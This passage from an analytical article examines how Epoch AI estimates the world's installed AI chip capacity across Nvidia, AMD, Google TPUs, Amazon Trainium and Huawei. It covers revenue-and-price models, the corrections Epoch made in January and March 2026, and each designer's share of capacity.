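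Epoch may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. This would fit the direction of both errors, but it would not explain the whole Blackwell shortfall. Removing the 300,000 surplus Hoppers would free up between $8 billion and $9 billion, enough for about 220,000 of the 460,000 Blackwells missing from the model.

Rescaling both generations to match Nvidia's figures would add about 0.9 million H100e to the January table, or 5% of its total. Most of this would fall in 2025, so growth in the year to September 2025 would rise from 3.3-fold to about 3.6-fold, and the doubling time would fall from 7.0 to 6.5 months. If part of the shortfall is the weaker B100, the correction would be smaller.

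### The correction of January 2026

The Hopper estimate closely matches Nvidia's disclosure partly because Epoch adjusted the model, which makes the match weaker evidence for the method. On 29 January 2026, Epoch AI reported that its Nvidia code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the error lowered the prices and raised the estimated number of chips. The Hopper count then appeared to exceed Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly. Together, the two changes barely altered the estimated total of H100s and H200s.

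According to Epoch's notes, it raised its H100 prices for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Nvidia's disclosure. There were also other reasons to raise them, such as the revenue from servers. The count is sensitive to these prices. With SemiAnalysis's price of $24,000 for both years, the estimate would be about 4.8 million Hoppers, 20% more than Nvidia disclosed.

Because the model was adjusted towards Nvidia's disclosed figure of 4 million, that figure is no longer an independent check on the Hopper count. The model would come close to it even if other parts of the model were wrong. The adjustment probably makes the Hopper count more accurate, since Nvidia knows its shipments better than outside analysts know its prices, but it does not show that the method would work for a company that discloses nothing.

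The revenue figures leave some doubt about the adjustment. Huang's $100 billion for 4 million chips works out at $25,000 each, below the centre of Epoch's price range in every year. Epoch estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would correspond to 5 million Hoppers at $25,000 each. Rounding, server parts and L40 sales may each explain part of the gap. Epoch's chip count is therefore fairly close to Nvidia's, but it is based on higher revenue and a higher price per chip.

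The Blackwell figure is still a better test, because Epoch AI left the 15% difference in place. It supports the general size of the estimate but not the narrow intervals. Epoch is more confident in its Nvidia estimates than in those for any other designer, partly because it thinks Nvidia's disclosures corroborate them. For Hopper, the disclosures are weaker support than that suggests. They also give only cumulative totals, so they cannot confirm how Epoch distributed Hopper sales between 2022 and 2025, and that distribution affects the growth rate.

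The January 2026 adjustment raised the assumed prices only for 2024 and 2025, which lowered estimated sales in those years relative to earlier ones and slightly slowed the estimated growth. A price error of the same percentage in every year would not change the doubling time.

In February 2025, Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20 chips in 2024, for more than $12 billion. Epoch's table lists about 963,000 for that year. The Reuters report was also one of Epoch's sources for the chip's price, so this comparison mainly supports Epoch's estimate of the H20's share of revenue.

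### Why AMD is harder to count

Epoch applies the same formula to AMD's AI chips, sold under the name Instinct, but it also has to estimate the revenue, because AMD reports a single figure for its data-centre division, which also sells EPYC processors for ordinary servers. Epoch relies mainly on AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, out of $12.6 billion for the division. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also said revenue from the MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch estimates the remaining quarters to fit these two statements.

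| Quarter | Data-centre revenue | Estimated AI chip revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | about $0.7 billion | assumption |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | over $1 billion | AMD's statement |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | about $1.5 billion | interpolation |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | about $1.8 billion | interpolation |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | $1.3–1.7 billion | estimated share |
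| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | estimated share |
| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | $1.7–2.4 billion | estimated share |

"Over $5 billion" is only a minimum for 2024. The four quarterly estimates add up to about $5.0 billion, so if this part of the model is wrong, it more likely undercounts chips than overcounts them.

Epoch is less certain about 2025, because it had no comparable annual figure and AMD's sales were unsteady. In April the United States restricted exports of the MI308, AMD's chip for China, and AMD took a charge of $800 million in the second quarter. Demand for another chip, the MI325X, was weak. Epoch estimates that AI chips fell from about half of AMD's data-centre revenue at the end of 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered when AMD introduced the MI350 series. The high end of the revenue range for that quarter is 1.6 times the low end,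 before accounting for uncertainty about prices, while the corresponding range for Nvidia is only about 4% wide.

AMD's prices are uncertain too. Epoch uses $10,000–15,000 for the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip of 2024, and Citi estimated that Microsoft pays about $10,000. Epoch's range for the MI325X is $10,000–20,000, because the chip sold poorly and large customers may have received discounts. For the MI300A, which AMD designed for scientific supercomputers, Epoch derived a price of $6,000–7,500 from the cost of El Capitan, which contains about 44,500 of the chips.

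AMD does not report sales by model either. This matters less for estimating AMD's capacity than Nvidia's, because AMD's prices have risen roughly in proportion to its chips' speed. At the prices in the January table, $1 billion buys between 88,000 and 106,000 H100e of capacity, whether it is spent on the MI300X, MI325X, MI350X or MI355X. If Epoch has the mix of models wrong, its chip count could be far off, but its capacity estimate would change only a little.

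The January table reflects the greater uncertainty about AMD's chips. In the second quarter of 2025, the high end of the interval is 2.1 times the low end for AMD's MI300X and 2.7 times for its MI325X, but less than 1.4 times for Nvidia's B200. Epoch also cites no shipment total from AMD to compare with its estimates.

Epoch AI's estimate of AMD's MI300A sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 looks doubtful. It is 52,000 chips, more than in any other quarter, but according to Epoch AI's notes, AMD delivered most of the El Capitan supercomputer's MI300As in the second and third quarters, and sales then declined. The estimated total of 114,000 is also more than two and a half times the number in El Capitan, though other supercomputers may have used some of the rest.

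Even a large error in the AMD count would have little effect on the worldwide total. The table lists about 790,000 AMD chips with a combined capacity of 1.0 million H100e, or 6% of the total for all designers. If the true number were 50% higher, the total would rise by about 3%.

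## Counting Google's and Amazon's in-house chips

Google and Amazon designed their AI chips for their own data centres. Customers such as Anthropic could rent TPUs through Google's cloud service, but until 2026 Google presumably owned every TPU. Epoch counts Nvidia's and AMD's chips by dividing sales revenue by price, but it cannot do this for chips that are not sold. Cloud revenue is a poor substitute because it mixes rent for these chips with rent for other hardware, and because a chip earns rent for years after its delivery.

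Epoch can estimate the number of Google's TPUs from the reported revenue of the company that sells them to Google. For Amazon's chips, it had to start from two building sites, and its first estimate was far too high.

### Google's spending with Broadcom

Google designs the general architecture of a TPU. Broadcom turns this into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI therefore starts with Broadcom's AI chip revenue, which was $12.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in early November 2024. Some of that came from networking chips. Broadcom's executives have said that custom processors, which the company calls XPUs, bring in roughly 65–70% of the total, or $8–8.5 billion.

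Broadcom had one other large XPU customer in 2024, Meta, which spent about $987 million with the company. Subtracting this leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion for TPUs. Meta disclosed the amount only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Some of Meta's spending may have been on networking chips, in which case Google's share of the XPU revenue was slightly larger.

The evidence for fiscal 2025 is weaker. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI chips, and a 65% share gives $13 billion for XPUs, but Epoch had no new figure to subtract for other customers, so it compared several estimates of Google's spending. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% between 2024 and 2025, and if its TPU purchases grew at the same rate, they reached $12–13 billion. A 90% share of Broadcom's XPU revenue would be about $12 billion, and analysts' models ranged from $11 billion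 to $13 billion. Since $13 billion would leave nothing for Broadcom's other customers, $12 billion or slightly less seems most plausible.

The January table is consistent with these amounts. Recalculating from its quarterly rows at Epoch's prices gives a TPU cost of about $7.1 billion for Broadcom's fiscal 2024 and about $11.8 billion for fiscal 2025.

### The price of a TPU

Nobody publishes what Google pays for a TPU either, so Epoch estimates what each generation costs to produce and adds Broadcom's profit. The production cost has four parts:

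- The processor die. Epoch divides the price of a silicon wafer among the working dies that TSMC can cut from it, which depends on the size of the die and the share that turn out faulty.
- High-bandwidth memory, priced by the gigabyte.
- Advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor and the memory.
- Power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing.

Memory is a large part of the cost of the newest chips. Specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* imply that the TPU v7 has 192 gigabytes of memory. Epoch usually assumes a price of $10–20 per gigabyte, which puts the chip's memory at between $1,900 and $3,800 of a total production cost of $4,600–5,500.

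Broadcom's gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The v6e, Google's main TPU of early 2025, cost Broadcom $1,600–1,900 to make. At the $1,750 midpoint, a 60% margin gives a price of $1,750 ÷ 0.4 = $4,375. Epoch's margin range is 50% to 65%, and its midpoint, 57.5%, gives a price of $4,118, close to Epoch's median of $4,100.

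Broadcom's margin affects the price more than the production cost does. With the cost fixed at $1,750, moving the margin from 50% to 65% raises the price from $3,500 to $5,000. With the margin fixed at 57.5%, varying the production cost across its whole range raises the price only from about $3,800 to $4,500.

The evidence on Broadcom's margin comes mostly from hints in its earnings calls. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently described them as lower, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45–50% in early 2026, Tan firmly disagreed, and Epoch takes his answer to imply 60–65%. At a 75% margin the v6e would cost $7,000, and the same spending would buy about 40% fewer chips than Epoch estimates.

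If Google spent $12 billion over the fiscal year, it spent an average of $3 billion per quarter. Epoch's table attributes about 93% of spending in the second quarter of 2025 to the v6e, which would be roughly $2.8 billion. Dividing by $4,100 per chip gives about 680,000 chips, or 630,000 H100e. The table lists 659,478 chips and 611,825 H100e.

Outside estimates of TPU prices mostly agree with Epoch's. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. It put the v7 at $8,000, against Epoch's $12,000, but other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000. Mint's *Nvidia and Broadcom's AI chips will go head-to-head. How they compare* (2026) gives a UBS range of $10,500–15,000 for TPUs generally. The v7 price matters most for 2026, when the v7 makes up much of production. If $8,000 were right, the same spending would buy 50% more v7s than at Epoch's price.

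### The mix of generations and the January 2026 revision

To convert spending into chip counts, Epoch must also estimate how much went to each chip generation each quarter. This is the least documented step, and Epoch relies heavily on conversations with analysts and TPU experts because Google and the press reveal little. These sources describe two production lines, one for cheaper chips suited to inference (v4, v5e, v6e) and one for large training chips (v5p, v7). On each line, production switches quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters.

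The table below combines Epoch's costs and prices with the H100e ratings in its January table. The last two columns are recalculations.

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $3,400 | 294,000 | 41,000 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
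| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

If Epoch assigns $1 billion of Google's spending to the v6e instead of the v5e, it counts a third fewer chips but three times as much capacity, because the v6e is more than four times as fast for about one and a half times the price. Google pays a price based on production cost, so its prices don't rise in line with speed. AMD's prices roughly do, so assigning spending to the wrong AMD chip hardly changes the capacity estimate.

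On 29 January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimated mix of TPU versions after feedback from experts. In the new mix, the v6e replaces the v5e more quickly and is dominant by the first quarter of 2025, and the v5p has a larger share of 2024. Epoch AI also lowered its range for Broadcom's recent margins from 50–70% to 50–65%. Estimated TPU capacity rose by 36%, the number of chips by 5% and their total cost by 3%.

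The lower margin probably explains most of the extra chips. Moving the midpoint of the margin range from 60% to 57.5% cuts every price by about 6%, which by itself would add about 6% to the chip count. The new mix therefore barely changed the number of chips but raised their combined capacity by more than a quarter.

The mix of chips matters even more for growth. In the January table, Google received 56% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2025 than in the first quarter of 2024, but their total capacity was 6.6 times as large. Most of the growth in Google's new capacity over that period therefore came from faster chips, and its timing depends on when Epoch assumes Google switched to each one. Production usually starts around the time of a chip's public preview, so Google's announcements limit how wrong these dates can be, but estimates for a single quarter can still be very uncertain. For the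 third quarter of 2024, when the v6e was just entering production, Epoch's 90% interval runs from 16,000 to 72,000 chips.

Epoch's description of its method is also inconsistent with its January table on the v5p. In the description, production continues at a fairly constant level through fiscal 2025, but in the table it falls from 134,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 32,000 in the second quarter of 2025, then to none. If production had stayed at 134,000 a quarter and Google had spent correspondingly less on the v6e, Google's new capacity in the first three quarters of 2025 would be about 13% lower.

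### TPU shipments in 2026

Somala and You (2026) updated the series on 4 November in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. They estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e. The previous quarter's shipments work out at about 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e.

The number of chips is barely higher than a year before. The January table lists 691,000 TPUs for the second quarter of 2025 and 781,000 for the third, but these were mostly v6es and added up to 0.6 million and 0.8 million H100e. By the third quarter of 2026 the average TPU counted as about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than a v7, which is consistent with the arrival of a newer chip. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom began production shipments of Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, in the quarter that ended in early August.

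That was also Broadcom's latest reported quarter when the finding appeared, so Epoch's third quarter must either be Broadcom's own, from May to July, or rely partly on a forecast. If it is Broadcom's, the company's revenue provides a rough check. Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* (2026) gives $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for the quarter, 73% of it from XPUs. That is $12.2 billion from XPUs, as much as Broadcom earned from all its AI chips in fiscal 2024. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would account for $9.6 billion, leaving a plausible $2.6 billion for other companies' chips.

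UBS had a higher forecast of 3.7 million TPU shipments for 2026, according to Mint, and expected Broadcom's AI revenue to be around $60 billion. That revenue forecast is close to the $58 billion Broadcom expects for the year, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner*. But if TPU shipments kept pace with Broadcom's AI revenue in the two quarters that Somala and You's finding does not cover, they would reach only about 2.7 million over Broadcom's fiscal year. Part of the gap may come from the difference between calendar and fiscal years, since shipments were rising quickly. The rest would mean that UBS and Epoch disagree about how many TPUs a given amount of Broadcom's revenue represents.

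### Sales to outside customers

Google's TPUs are no longer purely in-house chips. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Anthropic would need at least a million of them, which Anthropic and Google confirmed the next month. In December, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer that had ordered $10 billion worth of TPUs from his company, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google has also begun to sell complete TPU systems. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, started delivering them to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026.

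For 2024, Epoch took Broadcom's XPU revenue and subtracted what customers other than Google had spent. Because of these sales, doing the same for 2026 would leave out Anthropic's TPUs. Epoch now has to count all TPUs, whoever buys them, and subtract only chips of other designs. There are also more of those to subtract, since Broadcom has six XPU customers and CRN reports that it has started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip. None of the newer customers has a reason like Meta's to disclose what it spends.

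Anthropic's purchases are large enough for this to matter. Toyo Keizai reports that Anthropic has already overtaken Google as Broadcom's largest customer, while The Daily Upside expects Anthropic to become the largest buyer of XPUs as soon as 2027. Anthropic has also signed five-year equipment leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion. If Broadcom records some of that money over the life of the leases, its quarterly revenue will no longer show how many chips it delivered that quarter.

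When Google buys a TPU from Broadcom and resells it, both companies record revenue from the same chip, so adding estimates based on each company's revenue would count some TPUs twice. Alphabet described TPU system sales as a meaningful contributor to its cloud revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Anews' *Google unveils 2 specialized AI chip systems in growing Nvidia challenge* (2026). Using only Broadcom's revenue avoids double counting but records chips before they reach their users. Alphabet is building up an inventory of systems to sell and expects to receive most of the revenue from its existing sales agreements in 2027.

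Google still resells fewer chips than Broadcom's quarterly shipments might suggest. The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $12 billion in TPU sales for 2026, excluding rentals through Google's cloud. Even if customers paid no more per chip than Google does, $12 billion would buy at most a million v7s, and that figure also covers software and other hardware.

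Epoch AI's cost figures will also change in meaning. Up to 2025, they reflect what Google paid Broadcom. Once outsiders buy TPUs, Epoch plans to use the average price all customers pay, which includes any markup by Google. Estimated spending per chip could then jump even if the chips don't change.

Counting TPUs is also harder because Broadcom is no longer the only supplier. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has joined it for the eighth generation. UDN's *Google壯大搶輝達地盤 TPU出貨看到2029年 聯發科、博通受惠* reports research by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who attributes the large training chip, the TPU 8t, to MediaTek and the 8i to Broadcom. Kuo forecasts shipments of 8–9 million TPUs in 2027 and puts MediaTek's share at 45–50%. A count based only on Broadcom's revenue would miss nearly half of them and greatly understate the growth in Google's capacity. Epoch's November finding is explicitly about Broadcom's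 shipments, so it leaves out any chips MediaTek had delivered by then.

### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon designs its chips largely through Annapurna Labs, which it bought. It also uses two outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, but they reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon only about $4,000. Amazon doesn't publish quarterly Trainium revenue that Epoch could divide by a price to estimate the number of chips.

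In January 2026, Epoch AI inferred the number of Trainium2 chips from the two large sites of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Amazon had said that the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held nearly 500,000 of the chips in October 2025 and that it planned to have a million by the end of the year. Epoch used satellite images and statements like these to estimate that the site held about 714,000 in late December. It estimated that the other site, in Madison, Mississippi, held about 320,000, with a 90% range of 190,000 to 540,000. Amazon has not confirmed that the Mississippi site uses Trainium2.

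To get from these sites to all Trainium2 chips, Epoch needed to know what fraction of them the sites held:

all Trainium2 = chips at the two sites ÷ (the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch assumed that the two sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium chips. The upper end comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in the first quarter of 2025, largely before the sites opened, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. Epoch's "rough guess" was that Anthropic accounted for 60–90% of all Trainium2 chips. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed far more of the chips than Amazon did for its own services.

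With the middle of each range, the formula gives 1.03 million ÷ (0.775 × 0.75), or about 1.8 million chips. Epoch's simulation gives a central estimate of 1.9 million and a 90% range of 1.3–2.7 million. But Epoch first published a figure of 2.5 million. The 1.03 million chips at the two sites would be only 41% of that total, slightly below the lowest share that Epoch's ranges allow (0.7 × 0.6, or 42%). The January calculation must have used somewhat different inputs from the ones Epoch now describes.

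On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced with its quarterly results that it had "1.4 million chips landed". This disclosure led to Epoch AI's correction in March, and Epoch uses the figure as its total for the end of 2025.

In Amazon's statement, "landed" could mean delivered or already running. If it means running, more chips had been delivered. The figure also seems to describe early February, so the total five weeks earlier was probably somewhat lower. These possible errors are in opposite directions, and Epoch suggests an uncertainty of perhaps 10%. An older forecast supports the new total. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year, and adding Epoch's revised estimate of 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million.

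The disclosed figure is within the 1.3–2.7 million range, but near the bottom. If the estimates for the two sites are right, those sites held 74% of all Trainium2 chips, whereas the middle of Epoch's assumptions implied 58%. The error therefore probably came more from guessing how many chips were elsewhere than from counting those at the sites.

In early December 2026 Epoch AI's table for the seven-month estimate still had the uncorrected quarterly numbers:

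| Period | Trainium2 in the January table | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | about 300,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | about 450,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,150,000 | about 650,000 |
| Total | 2,500,000 | about 1,400,000 |

The old rows have no confidence intervals, but they include a note in which Epoch says it is relatively confident that Amazon shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. The true number was no higher than 2 million.

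Amazon's total does not include delivery dates, so Epoch used a SemiAnalysis chart of production to help spread the chips over time. The resulting timeline is hard to reconcile with Epoch's own record of data centres. The timeline has about 750,000 Trainium2 chips delivered worldwide by the middle of 2025, but the record has about as many running at the two Rainier sites alone. Both can be true only if there were almost no Trainium2 chips anywhere else, yet SemiAnalysis describes Anthropic as having substantial Trainium capacity before those sites opened. Either the sites filled up later than Epoch thinks, or Amazon received more of its chips earlier than the timeline shows.

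Estimates for the rest of Amazon's chips are even less certain. SemiAnalysis's chart implies that Amazon produced about 200,000 of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, while figures from the research firm Omdia imply about a million. The January table uses a million and labels the estimate "more speculative". These chips are slow, so the fivefold gap amounts to only about 150,000 H100e. Epoch had no estimate for Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, and left it out. Morgan Stanley had forecast that Amazon would produce about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year.

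### How reliable the two counts are

Within three months of publishing its sales database, Epoch raised its estimate of Google's capacity by 36% and cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by 44%. These revisions were much larger than the 8% and 15% discrepancies between Epoch's Nvidia model and Nvidia's disclosure.

The published ranges gave little indication of this revision. Google's TPUs total 3.1 million H100e in the January table, which includes the 36% increase. Without it, the total would have been about 2.3 million. The revised ranges reach a total that low only if nearly every generation in every quarter is at the bottom of its 90% interval at once, which random errors in prices and margins would almost never produce. Such ranges are useful for judging uncertainty within a model, but they are little help in judging the chance that experts will persuade Epoch to change the model.

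Amazon's disclosure has made the Trainium2 total fairly reliable. Epoch AI still ranks Trainium as its least certain estimate because it relies on indirect evidence, but that reason now applies mainly to Amazon's other chips and to the timing of deliveries. Google has not disclosed its TPU volumes, so the TPU count has not been checked in the same way. The January revision replaced some expert judgements with others. The new mix is probably better than the old one, but a total from Google could still change the estimate by as much as the January revision did.

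The corrections almost cancelled out in the worldwide total, because the TPU revision added about 0.8 million H100e and the Trainium2 correction removed about 0.7 million. The Trainium2 error also had little effect on growth, because it was proportionally similar in every period. With the corrected numbers, installed capacity in the table still grows 3.3-fold in the year to September 2025. A mistake about TPUs would matter more now. At the rate Broadcom was shipping them in the third quarter of 2026, a 36% error would amount to 0.7 million H100e in one quarter, as much as Epoch's entire Trainium2 correction.

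## Each designer's share of the total, and the chips left out

Nvidia's chips made up about two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity in mid-2026, as recalculated from Epoch's figures. According to the Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone provided 50% of the capacity, measured in peak 8-bit operations. Nvidia's older chips add about 5 million H100e in Epoch's January table. If the total grew 2.6-fold from about 12.2 million H100e in mid-2025, as Li found, it reached about 32 million, and the older chips made up another 16%.

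The January table allows a full breakdown by designer through September 2025, the end of the last quarter with complete data. The shares below come from summing its central estimates.

| Designer | Installed capacity (H100e) | Share in the January table | Share after the Trainium2 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 64.5% | 66.8% |
| Google | 2.8 million | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| Amazon | 1.5 million | 9.0% | 5.7% |
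| AMD | 1.0 million | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Huawei | 0.6 million | 3.5% | 3.6% |

The last column uses Epoch's lower count of Trainium2 chips and assumes that Amazon received half of its deliveries for late 2025 by the end of September. Amazon's capacity falls to about 0.9 million H100e, and every other designer's share rises in proportion. If SemiAnalysis is right that Amazon made only 200,000 of its older chips in 2024, rather than the million in the table, Amazon's share would be just under 5%.

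No plausible error in these counts would eliminate Nvidia's lead, but its exact share is uncertain. If the TPU count is too high or too low by a factor of 1.36, the size of Epoch's January revision, Google's share could be from 14% to 22%, and Nvidia's from 63% to 70%. Amazon's and AMD's shares are too close to rank with confidence.

### Chips, computing power and money

The shares change a great deal with the unit of measurement. The next table covers the same period and includes the Trainium2 correction.

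| Designer | Share of chips | Share of H100e | Share of purchase cost | Cost per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 81% | $21,500 |
| Google | 29% | 18% | 7% | $7,200 |
| Amazon | 11% | 6% | 2% | $5,900 |
| AMD | 4% | 6% | 4% | $9,800 |
| Huawei | 6% | 4% | 6% | $31,700 |

(Amazon's costs cover only Trainium2, because Epoch lists no price for the older chips.)

Google's share of the number of chips is four times its share of their total cost. The average TPU in the table costs about $3,700 and counts as 0.52 H100 equivalents, while the average Nvidia chip costs about $25,000 and counts as 1.16. The TPU average is low partly because the v5e, a cheap inference chip, makes up 44% of the TPUs but only 17% of their capacity.

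TPUs are slower than Nvidia's chips because they are smaller, but they cost less for their speed mostly because Broadcom makes less profit on them. Per H100e, Epoch estimates that a B200 costs Nvidia about $2,500 to produce and sells for about $14,600, while a v6e costs Broadcom about $1,900 to produce and sells to Google for about $4,400. The B200 therefore costs about a third more to produce but more than three times as much to buy. This comparison slightly overstates the price gap, because Epoch's B200 price includes some other parts of the system the chip comes in.

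The purchase costs also cover different things. Nvidia's price has to cover the cost of designing the chip, while the TPU price that Epoch AI uses is only what Google pays Broadcom. Google pays its own chip designers separately, so its 7% share understates what it spends on TPUs. The cost column is a reasonable guide to how much buyers spend on chips, but a poor guide to how much computing power they get.

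Nvidia's lead is wider on Epoch's index for agentic inference than on the H100e scale. The same Russian report puts Blackwell at about 73% of the capacity in mid-2026, with 47% from the B300 and GB300 and 26% from the B200 and GB200. Google's TPU v7 accounts for about 14%. The remaining 13% covers every other chip, including Nvidia's Hoppers, Google's older TPUs, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's total must therefore lie between 73% and 86%.

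This ranking depends heavily on Blackwell's actual performance. In Epoch's check, a GB300 reached only half of its predicted throughput. If all Blackwell chips did the same and every other chip performed as predicted, Blackwell's share would drop from 73% to about 57%, not far above its share of peak operations.

### Nvidia's share of new capacity

A share of installed capacity changes slowly, because it includes everything sold since 2022. A decline in Nvidia's position would appear first in its share of each quarter's new capacity:

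| Quarter | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon and Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 64% | 14% | 6% | 16% |
| Q2 2024 | 63% | 13% | 11% | 13% |
| Q3 2024 | 63% | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | 66% | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Q1 2025 | 66% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | 65% | 22% | 4% | 10% |
| Q3 2025 | 64% | 21% | 5% | 9% |

These figures include the Trainium2 correction, with Amazon's deliveries spread evenly over 2024 and over each half of 2025. The last column is therefore only approximate for individual quarters.

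Nvidia's share barely changed over these seven quarters. It fell by about two percentage points after the end of 2024, but that is well within the error of the estimates. Epoch's model includes fewer Blackwell chips than Nvidia says it shipped. Scaling the model to match Nvidia's figures puts the share at 67–68% in each of the last four quarters.

The total stayed stable, but the shares of Nvidia's competitors changed considerably. Google's share grew by about half, while AMD's fell from 13% in the third quarter of 2024 to 5% a year later. Counting only Nvidia's and Google's chips, Nvidia's share of new capacity fell from 87% in the third quarter of 2023 to 75% two years later. Part of this fall depends on Epoch's uncertain dates for Google's switch to the faster v6e.

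A comparison that starts before 2024 would make the decline look much steeper. Nvidia's share in the January table drops from 84% in the last quarter of 2023 to 62% in the first quarter of 2024 only because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin then.

Nvidia kept its share in 2025 by selling faster chips rather than more of them. Its sales fell from about 1.2 million chips in the first quarter to 1.0 million in the third, but the combined capacity of the chips sold rose by 40%. Most of the first-quarter chips were H20s, H100s and H200s, while 86% of those sold in the third quarter were Blackwells.

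Epoch's later findings suggest that Nvidia's share held steady into 2026. Total installed capacity grew by about 19.6 million H100e in the year to mid-2026. Blackwell chips made up about 12.4 million of that, and the few Hopper chips still on sale bring Nvidia's share to about 64%, the same as in the third quarter of 2025. Any H200s that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 would raise the share slightly.

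The third quarter of 2026 may have been weaker for Nvidia. Somala and You estimate that TPU shipments doubled that quarter to 2 million H100e. The growth of the installed total implies worldwide sales of roughly 6 million H100e in the second quarter, so TPUs made up about a sixth of sales. If worldwide sales rose by 20–25% in the third quarter, the TPU share rose to about a quarter. Nvidia was between chip generations at the time, and Epoch AI notes that it had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July, so any dip might not last.

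Industry forecasts also suggest that Nvidia will gradually lose share. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia at about 70% of the AI chip market and cites a forecast that shipments of custom chips will grow by 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for GPUs. The same forecast expects servers with custom chips to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. The growth rates imply that this share was about 24% in 2025. But the forecast counts shipments, and a company can ship fewer chips and still sell more computing power, as Nvidia did in 2025.

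A designer's share doesn't measure how much computing power it controls. Nvidia owns very little of the hardware it designs and rents computing power for some of its own research, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that the five largest American cloud and data-centre companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google owns the most because of its TPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use and rent from cloud companies instead, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) list Oracle, OpenAI and Meta as TPU customers alongside Anthropic.

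### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei publishes neither its chip sales nor enough financial detail for a revenue model, so Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. For 2024, the Chinese outlet 36Kr reported about 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, SemiAnalysis and the research firm Bernstein both estimated 450,000, and the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Only SemiAnalysis estimated the number of newer 910C chips, at about 50,000. Epoch settled on 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs.

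The estimates for 2025 differ far more, in both the number of chips and the mix of models. The last column converts each estimate into H100e using the ratios in Epoch's January table.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | at most 150,000 |
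| Epoch | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, half of Epoch's number. Epoch sides with SemiAnalysis because the firm specialises in semiconductors and its analysis is much more detailed. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported memory until the United States tightened its export controls.

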